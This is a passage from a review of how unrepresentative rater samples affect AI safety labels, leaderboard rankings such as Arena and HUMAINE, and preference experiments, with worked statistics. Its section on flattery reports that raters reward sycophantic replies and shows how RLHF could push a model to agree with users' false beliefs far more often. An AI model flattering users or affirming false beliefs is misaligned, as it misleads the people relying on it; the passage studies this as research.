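| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| DICES-990 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 13.1% |
| CREHate | 5.6% | 0.4% | 11.1% |
| D3CODE | 0.8% | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| Severity | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| NLPositionality | 10.5% | 1.7% | 1 of 9 items |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.4% | Not calculated |
| CulturalFrames | 4.4% | 18.4% | Not calculated |

The average fall was 5.2% for demographics and 5.1% for cultural zone. The cultural zone average drops to 3.2% without CulturalFrames, where the fall was 18.4%. Raters from each culture judged different images in that dataset, so some of its fall may come from the images. In six of the eight datasets, cultural zone still improved the model after Saakyan and colleagues accounted for demographics.

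For the last column, they divided the map into four quadrants. One of its scales runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. For each item, they used the ratings to estimate the probability that most people in a quadrant would call it unsafe. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that exactly one quadrant would call it unsafe. Raters drawn only from the other quadrants would label such an item safe. One example from D3CODE is a comment that scolds the Roman Catholic Church for being slow to "wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expressive quadrant found it offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant did.

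About 10% of items were culturally sensitive. That figure is the sum of the mistakes from leaving out each of the four quadrants in turn, and no single pool would lead to all of them. A pool drawn only from the secular, self-expressive quadrant, which includes the United States, would miss between 8% and 11% of items in the four larger datasets. It would also miss any items that two or more of the other quadrants found unsafe, which the definition of culturally sensitive excludes.

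Some of the culturally sensitive items are probably due to chance. Suppose 40% of people in each of two quadrants would call a reply unsafe, and five people from each quadrant rate it. The quadrants have the same views, but the reply will still count as culturally sensitive 27% of the time. Under a stricter rule that required a probability of 0.7, the share of culturally sensitive items fell to about 3%. Chance can't explain all the differences, though. In DICES-990, whose raters lived in the United States and India, 107 conversations were unsafe only to the Indian quadrant and 23 only to the American one. If the two countries had the same views, chance should have produced similar numbers of each.

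### Why a weak predictor can change a label

Even when group membership predicts little about an individual rater, the mix of groups in a sample can change a label, because averaging cancels out individual differences but not differences between groups.

Suppose raters come from two equally large groups, and membership accounts for 5% of the variance in their strictness. The groups' averages are then 0.45 standard deviations apart. If a researcher picks one person from each group, the one from the stricter group will be the stricter of the two only 63% of the time. But consider a reply that half of all raters would call unsafe. In the stricter group 59% would object, and in the other group 41%. A large panel from the first group would label the reply unsafe and a large panel from the second would label it safe. (This assumes that strictness follows a bell curve and alone determines the answer.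 Raters also react to particular items in ways that their strictness doesn't predict, which would narrow the gap.)

Leaving a culture out of the sample can change the labels of borderline items only. If 95% of the stricter group objected to a reply, 88% of the other group would too, and both panels would label it unsafe. Safety datasets contain unusually many borderline items because researchers look for them. DIVE prioritized images that had split earlier raters, and D3CODE chose half of its comments because they were likely to cause disagreement. The 10% figure therefore probably overstates how often a missing culture would change the label of an ordinary chatbot reply.

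*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) shows the same contrast in real ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries and eight regions, with at least 500 people from each region. Each person rated 40 items, nearly all of them social media comments, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". In the main analysis, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39.5% of the variance in ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions. Yet 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating ran from 0.80 in Oceania and in the Sinosphere (China and some of its neighbours) to 1.19 in Arab countries. That gap is about a tenth of the scale, as wide as the largest gap between American racial groups in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings.

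These regional averages also come from narrow samples. Davani and colleagues used only English comments and accepted only raters who said they read and wrote English well. An Egyptian who does so and belongs to an online survey panel may be no more typical of Egypt than a Prolific worker is of the United States. The team wanted at least 15% of each region's raters to be 50 or older, but in sub-Saharan Africa only 10% were. In China more than two-thirds were between 30 and 50, and the researchers suspect that the country's very low ratings partly reflect that pool. Language may also have affected the ratings. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. People in mostly English-speaking regions probably didn't understand English worse, so perhaps some raters elsewhere guessed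 when they didn't understand a comment.

### Chatbot conversations and generated images

A group term adds the same amount to every item, so it can miss disagreements that arise on only some items. To find such disagreements, researchers need many ratings of the same item from each group. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides them for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. For DICES-990, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. For DICES-350, the team recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and each person judged all 350 conversations. Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems in each conversation. A rater who answered "yes" to any question was counted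 as judging the conversation unsafe.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyses the ratings. In one conversation it describes, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. An all-White pool would have labelled the conversation safe, whereas the full pool of 104 labelled it unsafe by 61 votes to 35, with the rest unsure. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how wide such gaps usually are.

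Across all the conversations, race had no clear effect on its own once Homan and colleagues controlled for gender, age and education, but the combination of race and gender did matter. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Some of these groups were very small, however. The category that included East Asian raters had 24 people, counting both men and women.

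Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters in DICES-350 for poor work before the analysis. According to Homan and colleagues, one warning sign was an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters. A researcher then checked each flagged rater's answers by hand, but a careful rater with rare views would still have been more likely than others to be flagged.

The crowd raters differed from Google's safety experts more than they differed from one another. In DICES-350, the crowd's majority label contradicted the experts' label for 34% of conversations, and in nearly all of these the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". Whether a developer uses staff or members of the public as raters may therefore affect more labels than the ethnic mix of the public raters does.

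*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for images. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 prompts paired with the images generated from them. The 637 raters came from Prolific and belonged to 30 groups of nearly equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. This design is good for comparing groups, but its overall averages don't represent any country's population, because each ethnicity makes up about a fifth of the pool.

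Each rater scored how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The table shows the probability that a random member of the first group gave a higher score than a random member of the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
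| Ages 18 to 27 and ages 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The gaps by gender and ethnicity were less than half as wide for the question about other people. This fits the hypothesis, because that question is partly about something all the raters can observe.

Even the largest difference, 0.57, is weak. To see whether these differences could change labels, Rastogi and colleagues simulated an ordinary safety evaluation, in which a developer averages about five ratings. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that the group would usually flag and the others would usually pass. The South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 images that everyone else passed, or 5% to 6% of the 450 images that the team had classed as potentially biased. Age made little difference for violent and sexually explicit images.

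### Beliefs and habits

Demographics may matter mainly because they are loosely related to what people believe. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 641 Americans from Mechanical Turk, who rated 15 social media posts and then answered questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. The more a person agreed with racist beliefs, the less offensive they found these posts, with a correlation of −0.51. The correlation for conservative politics was −0.37. Black raters found the posts 0.30 standard deviations more offensive than White raters did, and women found them 0.32 standard deviations more offensive than men did.

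These figures are on different scales. As correlations, the differences are about 0.16 for gender and 0.10 for race (the second is lower partly because only 13% of the raters were Black). Racist beliefs account for 26% of the variation, politics for 14%, gender for 2.5% and race for 1% (these are the squared correlations).

A pool with the right demographics can therefore still give badly wrong averages. Suppose a developer has no Black raters, in a country where 13% of people are Black and the rest are White. By the two-group formula, its average rating of such posts will be 0.04 standard deviations too low. Another developer gets the ethnic mix right, but its raters' average score for racist beliefs is half a standard deviation below the country's. If the correlation holds across the whole country, this developer's average rating will be 0.26 standard deviations too high. That error is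 more than six times as large, and a table of the raters' demographics wouldn't show it.

The correlation with racist beliefs may be weak evidence. The questionnaire measured attitudes such as denial that racial inequality exists, and one of the five posts played down racism against Black people, so to some extent Sap and colleagues asked the same question twice. Five posts is also a very small sample. In a second study with 571 posts, they found associations in the same direction but with weaker statistical support.

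They also found that conservative raters were more likely than others to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A pool with too many conservatives would make prejudiced posts look too mild and harmless posts in this dialect look too toxic. A developer who checked only the average rating across both kinds of post might miss these errors, because they shift the average in opposite directions.

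Davani and colleagues measured broader values by giving D3CODE's participants a questionnaire about six moral concerns, each scored from 1 to 5, after they had rated the comments. People who scored a point above their country's average for "care", which means avoiding harm to others, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For "purity", which means avoiding physical and spiritual contamination, the effect was 0.05. Both effects are smaller than the 0.39-point gap between the regions with the highest and lowest ratings. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, but these values explain only a little of that. Some of the rest may come from differences in how freely people use the top of the scale.

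A model that learns from a person's past ratings can pick up such habits without anyone naming them. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the small language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings in five American datasets, including DICES-350. One version received only the text, another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an ID number for the rater. Demographics improved the predictions slightly, and the ID number improved them much more. Using both worked about as well as using the ID number alone.

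Demographics hardly helped the model predict ratings by people who were not in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues found out why by checking which raters in the training data had benefited. The gains came mostly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. Their descriptions identified them individually, so the model had learned how they rated rather than how people like them rate.

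A stronger model might learn more from raters' characteristics, but these may explain little of how people answer. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which they explained less than 10% of the variance in several datasets. Their own result concerns predictions for individuals, which can be poor even when group averages differ enough to change labels. The result does mean a developer who has recruited one 60-year-old Black woman with a degree shouldn't assume others like her would give the same answers.

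### Groups that gave the same advice

Some attitudes hardly differ between demographic groups even on average. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* asked 550 people, mostly from the United States and England, to choose the better of two actions in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a colleague who was spreading lies about one's work. Americans and English people chose the assertive action equally often, in 49% of cases, and so did men and women. The largest gap between groups of a reasonable size was between people aged 18 to 34, who chose the empathetic action in 47% of cases, and people aged 45 to 54, who chose it in 41%.

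This is the best evidence that a measurement of attitudes can survive a sample with the wrong demographic mix. However, each figure is an average over hundreds of dilemmas, so group differences in opposite directions would cancel out. Young people could be more willing than older people to confront a boss and less willing to confront a neighbour, and the two groups' averages would look the same. In the DICES data, race had no clear overall effect, yet Black and White raters differed by 34 points on the lynching tree item. The dispositions study had only ten raters per dilemma, too few from each group to check individual dilemmas for such differences.

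The agreement may also have arisen because participants were choosing good advice for someone else rather than reporting how they themselves would feel. In DIVE too, groups differed less when the question was about other people.

### When the task changes the answers

Changing what people do before rating can change their answers. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) reports an experiment with 104 Prolific workers in the United States and Canada. Each rated ten posts about immigration, religion or gender from 1 ("not harmful") to 5 ("clearly harmful"). The researchers wrote the posts so that their harmfulness would be debatable.

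Before rating the posts, 60 participants read a short story about a related dispute, such as a town hall meeting over housing for migrants. They then talked to a chatbot about their own experience for about five turns. A language model turned the conversation into a first-person account, which they could consult while rating. The other 44 participants went straight to the posts. The average harm rating was 3.12 in the first group and 2.78 in the second. People who had talked about their experience chose "clearly harmful" for 17.3% of posts, compared with 9.5% for the others. They also agreed with one another less, with an alpha of 0.07 compared with 0.11.

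The difference of 0.34 points is nearly as large as the gap between the highest and lowest regions in D3CODE, which also used a five-point scale. By contrast, the choice of participants made no significant difference. About half of them had direct experience of the subject, such as having migrated themselves. This group found the posts more relevant to themselves but did not rate them as more harmful than the other participants did.

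Munir and colleagues call the study preliminary. The participants who discussed their experience may have guessed that the researchers hoped they would notice more harm. The researchers' main argument against this is that agreement among participants fell, whereas a shared wish to please should have made their answers more alike. But participants could have felt the same pressure and responded to it to different degrees. The effect also varied by subject, with average harm ratings rising from 2.53 to 3.33 for posts about religion and barely changing for posts about gender, although each average covers at most ten posts.

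Instructions can also reduce differences between groups. Davani and colleagues gave half of their participants a definition of "extremely offensive" and let the other half use their own. Regional differences were smaller among participants who had the definition, but still significant.

Even with a representative sample, ratings could depend on the instructions. If two random samples of the population each followed one of Munir and colleagues' two procedures, their average ratings could still differ by a third of a point, and neither average would be the true harmfulness of the posts. A developer has to decide whether it wants people's first reactions or their considered ones before it can ask whether its raters are typical.

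### Comparing a model with public opinion

Some researchers compare models' answers with existing opinion surveys instead of recruiting raters. Aroyo and colleagues describe one such study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, in which Santurkar, Durmus and others gave models questions from US national surveys and measured how closely the answers matched those of different demographic groups. Durmus and others later made similar comparisons across cultures.

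Errors from a skewed sample can cancel when the same raters judge two models, but not when a researcher compares a model with the public, because the skew then affects only the human figure. If a survey is nine points off, the measured distance between the model and the public can be nine points off too.

Such an error can also change which of two models looks more representative. In the comparison of samples from late 2024, 57% of the Prolific sample and 66% of the Ipsos sample supported a ban on sentient AI. Suppose one model supports the ban in 50% of its answers and another in 70%. The first model is closer to the Prolific sample (7 points away, compared with 13 for the second), but the second is closer to the Ipsos sample (4 points away, compared with 16 for the first). On a yes-or-no question, the order reverses whenever the midpoint between the two models' figures, here 60%, lies between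 the survey's figure and the true one. This is most likely when the models resemble each other or fall on either side of the public's view.

Comparisons with particular groups are even harder. Only about 11 people in the Prolific sample had not finished high school, compared with about 114 in the smaller Ipsos sample. A researcher could learn almost nothing from 11 people about whether a model shares the views of Americans without a high school diploma, especially since those who join Prolific are not typical of that group.

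For these reasons, the human data in the comparison should come from a probability sample. Even probability samples were a few points off in Pew's test, so a researcher shouldn't give much weight to a difference of two or three points between models.

A good survey also can't show that a model behaves the way its answers suggest. In the dispositions study, all 25 models rated themselves low on impulsiveness in a questionnaire. Yet when they advised users on dilemmas on which people disagreed, most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

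Large differences between models and people can survive a poor sample. The human raters in the dispositions study were not a probability sample, but when they split about evenly, a typical model recommended the same action in more than 90% of its answers. An error of nine points in the human split would leave most of that gap in place. Some leading models also contradicted the human majority in 15% to 20% of cases in which at least eight out of ten raters agreed. If 80% of people who resemble the raters favour an action, a missing group that unanimously opposed it would have to make up more than 37.5% of the population to overturn that majority. With only ten raters, chance could produce some of these majorities, but the unrepresentative sample is unlikely to have reversed many of them.

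## Preferences between models and the rankings built on them

A skewed sample should often pick the right winner from a pair of models, because much of the error cancels when the same people judge both. But developers usually rank dozens of models at once, and a slight disagreement between groups can swap the order of two nearly tied models.

### How votes become a ranking

The best-known ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor types a prompt and sees replies from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one, calls a tie or says both are bad, and only then learns the models' names.

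Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each model has a score θ, and:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards usually convert them to Elo points, a scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^−(lead/400))

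A lead of 50 points, for example, gives A a 57% chance of winning a vote.

The Bradley-Terry formula takes no account of who is voting. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) object that this treats every vote as coming from an average person. They imagine two populations choosing among six models, a to f. In one, 60% of people rank the models from a down to f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the other, tastes are much more mixed, but every pair of models still splits the vote 60 to 40. Bradley-Terry gives both populations the same ranking, with a first and f last. Everyone in the mixed population has a, b or c as their favourite, but 40% of the divided population rank those three last. A ranking can therefore be correct for a population and still be bad advice for a large minority of it. An unrepresentative sample could also reverse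 the divided population's ranking, if the minority supplied just over half the voters.

HUMAINE, a ranking project at the recruitment company Prolific, uses an extended formula, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). It starts with A's advantage over B for a particular voter:

advantage = (θA − θB) + (uA − uB)/√3

Here uA is the sum of three adjustments to A's score, for the voter's age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. An adjustment is positive if that group likes the model more than other groups do. The chances of each result are then:

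chance that A wins = e^advantage / (e^advantage + e^−advantage + ν)

chance of a tie = ν / (e^advantage + e^−advantage + ν)

ν measures how readily people call a tie. If two models are equally good, a tie rate of 10% corresponds to a ν of 0.22. The method assumes that the adjustments for groups are small, so a group gets a large adjustment only if it has a fair number of votes. Finally, the method weights the groups by their shares in the census.

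### Twenty-two groups of voters

Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to compare 28 models, most of them released in 2025 or shortly before. Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked an overall winner or declared a tie, then answered four narrower questions in the same way, such as which model performed the task better. Recruitment covered 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

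Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. A DeepSeek model was a clear second. The margins shrank further down the ranking, until many models were statistically indistinguishable.

Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked 2nd among British participants aged 18 to 34 and 10th among those aged 55 and over. In the United States, it ranked 1st in the younger group and 5th in the older one.

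Some of this movement must be due to chance, since nearly tied models change places easily. But chance should affect all three kinds of group, so it probably doesn't explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity.

The leader's 95.6% applies to the combined, census-weighted population. A developer that asked only young Americans would have picked Magistral Medium. The figure accounts for the limited number of votes, but not for the possibility that people aged 55 and over on Prolific have different tastes from others their age. All the participants came from Prolific's panel, and all three authors work for the company, which sells access to it. They criticize other leaderboards for letting voters select themselves, but that criticism also applies to some extent to a panel that people choose to join. HUMAINE also didn't balance its groups by education, on which Prolific's "representative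 sample" had been badly skewed.

The formula also cannot represent a preference that exists only among, say, older Black voters, because it adds a voter's three adjustments together. Petrova and colleagues checked the assumption that adjustments add up for tie rates, but not for the choice of winner. For politics and ethnicity in the United Kingdom, half of the variation in tie rates came from particular combinations of the two, but one of those combinations had only 26 observations.

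Changing the question could shift a model's rank as much as changing the voters. Grok 3 ranked 2nd for task performance and 8th for communication style. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Participants mostly wanted information, often about health, sport, technology or cooking, so few of their conversations can have tested a model's ethics. Ranking models on safety would require conversations in which they could behave badly.

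### What the 1% figure measures

By June 2026 the project had grown to 51 models. The opening summary of Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* states that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge. Although this seems to conflict with a model falling from 2nd to 10th, the two findings are compatible given what Prolific measured.

The 1% is how well a rater's demographic group predicts how much they write in optional comments, which Prolific uses to measure engagement. It doesn't measure which model they prefer.

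Prolific also sorted votes into three styles of judging, based on how people's answers to the four narrower questions matched their overall choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the answers favoured the overall winner. In 41%, some answers favoured the winner and the others were ties, and in 17% at least one answer went against the overall choice. These styles were only very weakly linked to demographic groups, with a Cramér's V of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). But people with the same style can prefer different models, as when a young man finds Magistral better in every respect and an older woman finds Gemini better in every respect.

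Later in the report, Prolific says the 1% refers to predicting one person's vote from their age or country, which neither of these results measures directly. It also reports that DeepSeek's models and the flagship model of the Chinese developer Qwen rank three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in Britain. Prolific's explanation is that slight leanings in individual votes can add up to a change in rank, and the arithmetic supports this.

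Suppose a voter's group explained 1% of the variance in votes between two equally good models, and the voters formed two groups of the same size. The variance of an evenly split vote is 0.25, and 1% of that is 0.0025. The square root, 0.05, is how far each group's vote share is from 50%, so one group chooses model A 55% of the time and the other chooses it 45% of the time. Knowing a voter's group would help predict the vote only slightly better than a coin toss, but a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points.

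A small change in votes can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena in May 2026. (The paper converts this lead into a 53% chance of winning, but the rating formula gives 57%.) If the models were evenly spaced, they would be about one point apart. A model could then climb four places by winning 50.6% of its votes against an equally rated model instead of 50%, or six more votes in every thousand.

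The same tilt matters little when one model is far ahead. All the voters in the table come from the group that is 35 points less favourable to the leading model than the population is.

| True lead | Leader's win rate in the population | Leader's win rate in the one-group sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50.1% | 45.1% |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 52.2% |
| 200 points | 76.0% | 72.1% |

The one-group sample gives the wrong winner only when the models are nearly tied. A developer could safely use such a sample to report that people prefer the best model to a mediocre one, but not that one model ranks fourth and another seventh.

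### When the wrong people choose

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) simulated what happens when an unrepresentative panel picks a model for everyone. Participants had scored the dataset's 21 models in late 2023. Those models are long out of date, but the simulation is about the effect of who is on the panel.

Kirk and colleagues started with the Americans in PRISM, whom they had recruited to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. They repeatedly drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from this whole group, and panels of 100 that contained only men, only White people or only people aged 45 and over. For each panel, they picked the model with the highest average score, then looked at how highly everyone else had scored that model.

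Small panels were more likely than large ones to pick a model that people liked less. All-male panels tended to pick worse models for the American sample as a whole than mixed panels of the same size. All-White panels seemed to do slightly better than mixed panels for the whole sample, but the models they picked suited non-White people less well, which a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed.

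Americans gave even the most popular model the highest score only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

PRISM's regional rankings are weaker evidence. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. But the dataset lists only 60 people under Asia and 118 under Africa, and chance alone could have moved a model several places in samples this small. When Kirk and colleagues drew random panels of 100, noise spread support fairly evenly over the top ten models.

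They also warn that their panels may have differed in what they talked about as well as in what they liked. If men and women ask about different subjects, an all-male panel will choose a model that is good at the subjects men ask about. Subject certainly affected the ranking. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

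For the same reason, it is hard to say why PRISM and Chatbot Arena disagree. Across the 14 models tested in both, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, and Zephyr did better. PRISM's participants were more diverse, but they also discussed values and controversies, whereas Arena's visitors asked more about coding and other tasks. In 73% of the PRISM cases where a reply contained a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but…", people chose a model that had not refused. Controversial prompts therefore put cautious models at a disadvantage, regardless of who votes.

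Kirk and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the scores. The top and bottom of the ranking hardly changed, but the models in the middle moved around.

### Voters who select themselves

Arena's public data records each vote's date, language and type of task, but not who voted. Nobody can use it to check the voters' age or education, or to tell whether a thousand votes came from a thousand people or from fifty enthusiasts. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that the site's users lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools. Visitors may also type short prompts to test the models instead of doing real work with them, in which case the votes could mislead even if the voters were typical.

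Moondra and colleagues analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models and concluded that the overall ranking is largely misleading. Part of their case is that roughly 70% of decisive votes are cancelled by opposite votes on the same pair. That rate can occur even when voters prefer one model in each pair by nearly two to one. If the preferred model wins 65 of every 100 votes, the 35 votes against it cancel 35 of the votes for it, for a total of 70.

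The results on language are more worrying. Grok 4 was in the top five overall but came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Scores were much further apart within a single language or language family than in random groups of votes, which suggests that speakers of the same language agree more than the overall ranking implies. However, the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes, in which a model could come last after losing once or twice. A model that writes clumsy Arabic should also lose votes in Arabic, so the differences may reflect the models' abilities rather than the voters' tastes. Whatever the cause, a developer should not rely on votes from English speakers to choose a model for Arabic speakers.

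Closely ranked models can change places even when the voters stay the same. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports such changes for Chatbot Arena and for similar leaderboards in vision, web design and search. It also cites work in which adding a few hundred fake votes to 1.7 million real ones significantly changed the top of the ranking.

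### Combining groups that disagree

If groups want different models, a more representative sample will make the average more accurate, but it won't produce a ranking that suits everyone. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule to protect large minorities. If a leaderboard recommends its top k models, no more than 1/k of users should prefer some other model to all of them. In the population that splits 60 to 40, 40% of people prefer f to a, b and c. That is more than a third, so the usual top three breaks the rule, and f should move up. To apply the rule, a leaderboard needs several comparisons from each person, because a single vote shows little about which models that person would reject.

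Another approach is to give up on a single ranking. A maximal lottery gives each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn by lot will win at least half the votes, on average, against any rival. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show that this method is sensitive to who votes. Among English speakers, 80% prefer model 1 to model 2, 80% prefer model 1 to model 3, and 80% prefer model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers' majority preferences form a cycle, with 80% preferring model 1 to model 2, 80% preferring model 2 to model 3, and 80% preferring model 3 to model 1.

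If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 beats both its rivals and the lottery always picks it. At 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery picks each of them about half the time.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore suggest a "robust lottery", which uses each model with a probability chosen to give the best worst-case result across a range of possible mixes. If any mix of English and Spanish speakers is possible, the lottery uses model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third. It wins at least 40% of votes in both groups against any rival. Model 1 alone would win only 20% of Spanish speakers' votes against model 3.

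On real Arena votes grouped by language, the ordinary lottery put nearly all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust version divided it among Gemini and three other models. This helped the worst-served groups and slightly hurt the best-served ones. On the five most disputed pairs of models, which were not typical, two language groups picked at random preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time.

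A robust lottery suits convenience samples because it doesn't need the right proportion of each group. But it needs enough votes from every group, so it can't help people the sample leaves out. The developer must also be willing to run several models.

### Do people prefer safer replies?

Safety researchers often want to compare a harmful reply with an edited version of it, and the difference between the two may be large enough that an unrepresentative sample still gives a reliable result. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) tested a small language model that rewrites other models' replies to remove bias, insults and similar problems. Their 57 participants chose the rewritten reply 66.8% of the time. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that participants' location, first language or experience affected this overall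 preference.

That is weak evidence that such differences don't exist. For people whose first language was South Asian, the estimated odds of choosing the rewritten reply were half those of native English speakers. The English speakers chose it 69% of the time, so halving their odds gives about 52%, which is almost no preference. But this group had only nine people, too few to show whether the difference was real. On the questions about fairness, though, non-native speakers were significantly less likely to choose the rewritten reply.

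All the participants worked for the same multinational company, and 49 of the 57 had experience with AI, so the study can't show whether early school leavers would share their preference. But *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) found significant demographic divides in which model replies to dilemmas people preferred.

The topic affected participants' choices far more than anything Candello and colleagues recorded about the participants themselves. In three prompts that tested how well the rewriting removed harm, the rewritten reply won 98% of choices on moral values, 90% on self-defence and 9% on patriotism, an average of 66%. A developer could recruit a perfectly representative sample of the public and still get a very high or very low win rate by choosing which of these topics to include.

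### The reward for flattery

Some preferences are a problem even if everyone shares them. People often vote for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Prolific used a language model to score how sycophantic each reply in HUMAINE was. If two replies are otherwise evenly matched, one that is a standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival is estimated to win about 57% of the time (an odds ratio of 1.33). That estimate pools all the models, and it fell to 53% (an odds ratio of 1.12) after Prolific adjusted for each model's overall strength.

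Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but this seems backwards. Weak models lose more often, so if they were the sycophantic ones, the pooled estimate would be too low. For it to be too high, the more sycophantic models must have won more often for other reasons. The smaller estimate is still the better guide to how much flattery itself helps a model win, because it doesn't attribute the effects of a model's other strengths to flattery.

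Removing the advantage that models gained from flattery, length and unfounded confidence had little effect on Prolific's leaderboard. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original, although Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 5th to 10th. Even with a correlation that high across 51 models, closely matched models can easily change places.

The two estimates matter more when a developer trains a model on the votes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can magnify a small bias. The reward model, which predicts what raters will prefer, learns to score agreement slightly higher than correction. In an idealised version of RLHF, training then multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward), where β measures how hard the developer optimises, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

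Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose agreeing replies are one standard deviation more sycophantic than corrections but otherwise equally good, and β is 10. With the smaller odds ratio of 1.12, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.12^10, or about 3.1, and the model ends up agreeing 44% of the time. With the pooled odds ratio of 1.33, the figure is 81%. A developer who trained on the pooled votes without allowing for the models' other strengths would risk the higher rate. Recruiting a representative sample would not prevent this if the wider public likes flattery as much as Prolific's raters do.

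## Differences between experimental conditions

Votes show whether people like flattery but not how it affects them. A researcher can measure this treatment effect by randomly assigning people to a flattering chatbot or a critical one and comparing what they think or do afterwards. Because everyone comes from the same skewed pool, the averages for both chatbots may be wrong while the difference between them is right. Many experiments measure attitudes, so this possibility is awkward for the hypothesis that narrow samples give wrong results about attitudes.

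Suppose a developer randomly gives half its testers a polite chatbot and the other half a rude one, which makes remarks like the one about paying attention at school, then asks whether they would use it again. If rudeness lowers the share who would by 10 percentage points among both graduates and people who left school early, testing only graduates will give the correct effect, even if graduates are more willing to use either version again.

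### Two premises

The effect in a narrow sample will match the effect in the population if either of these is true:

- The effect is similar for everyone, so it doesn't matter who takes part.
- The effect varies, but the people it affects strongly are no more and no less likely to take part than anyone else.

The graduates' result is right for the first reason. As an example of the second, suppose rudeness lowers the developer's score by 20 points among easily offended people and doesn't change it among everyone else. If half the country and half the pool are easily offended, the average drop will be 10 points in both.

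Meng's identity covers both cases when applied to the effect on each person instead of each person's answer. The error then depends on how much the effect varies between people, which is zero under the first premise, and on the correlation between the effect and taking part, which is zero under the second. A sample is misleading only if both premises fail, as in the earlier comparison of models A and B, where the two age groups preferred different models and few raters were older.

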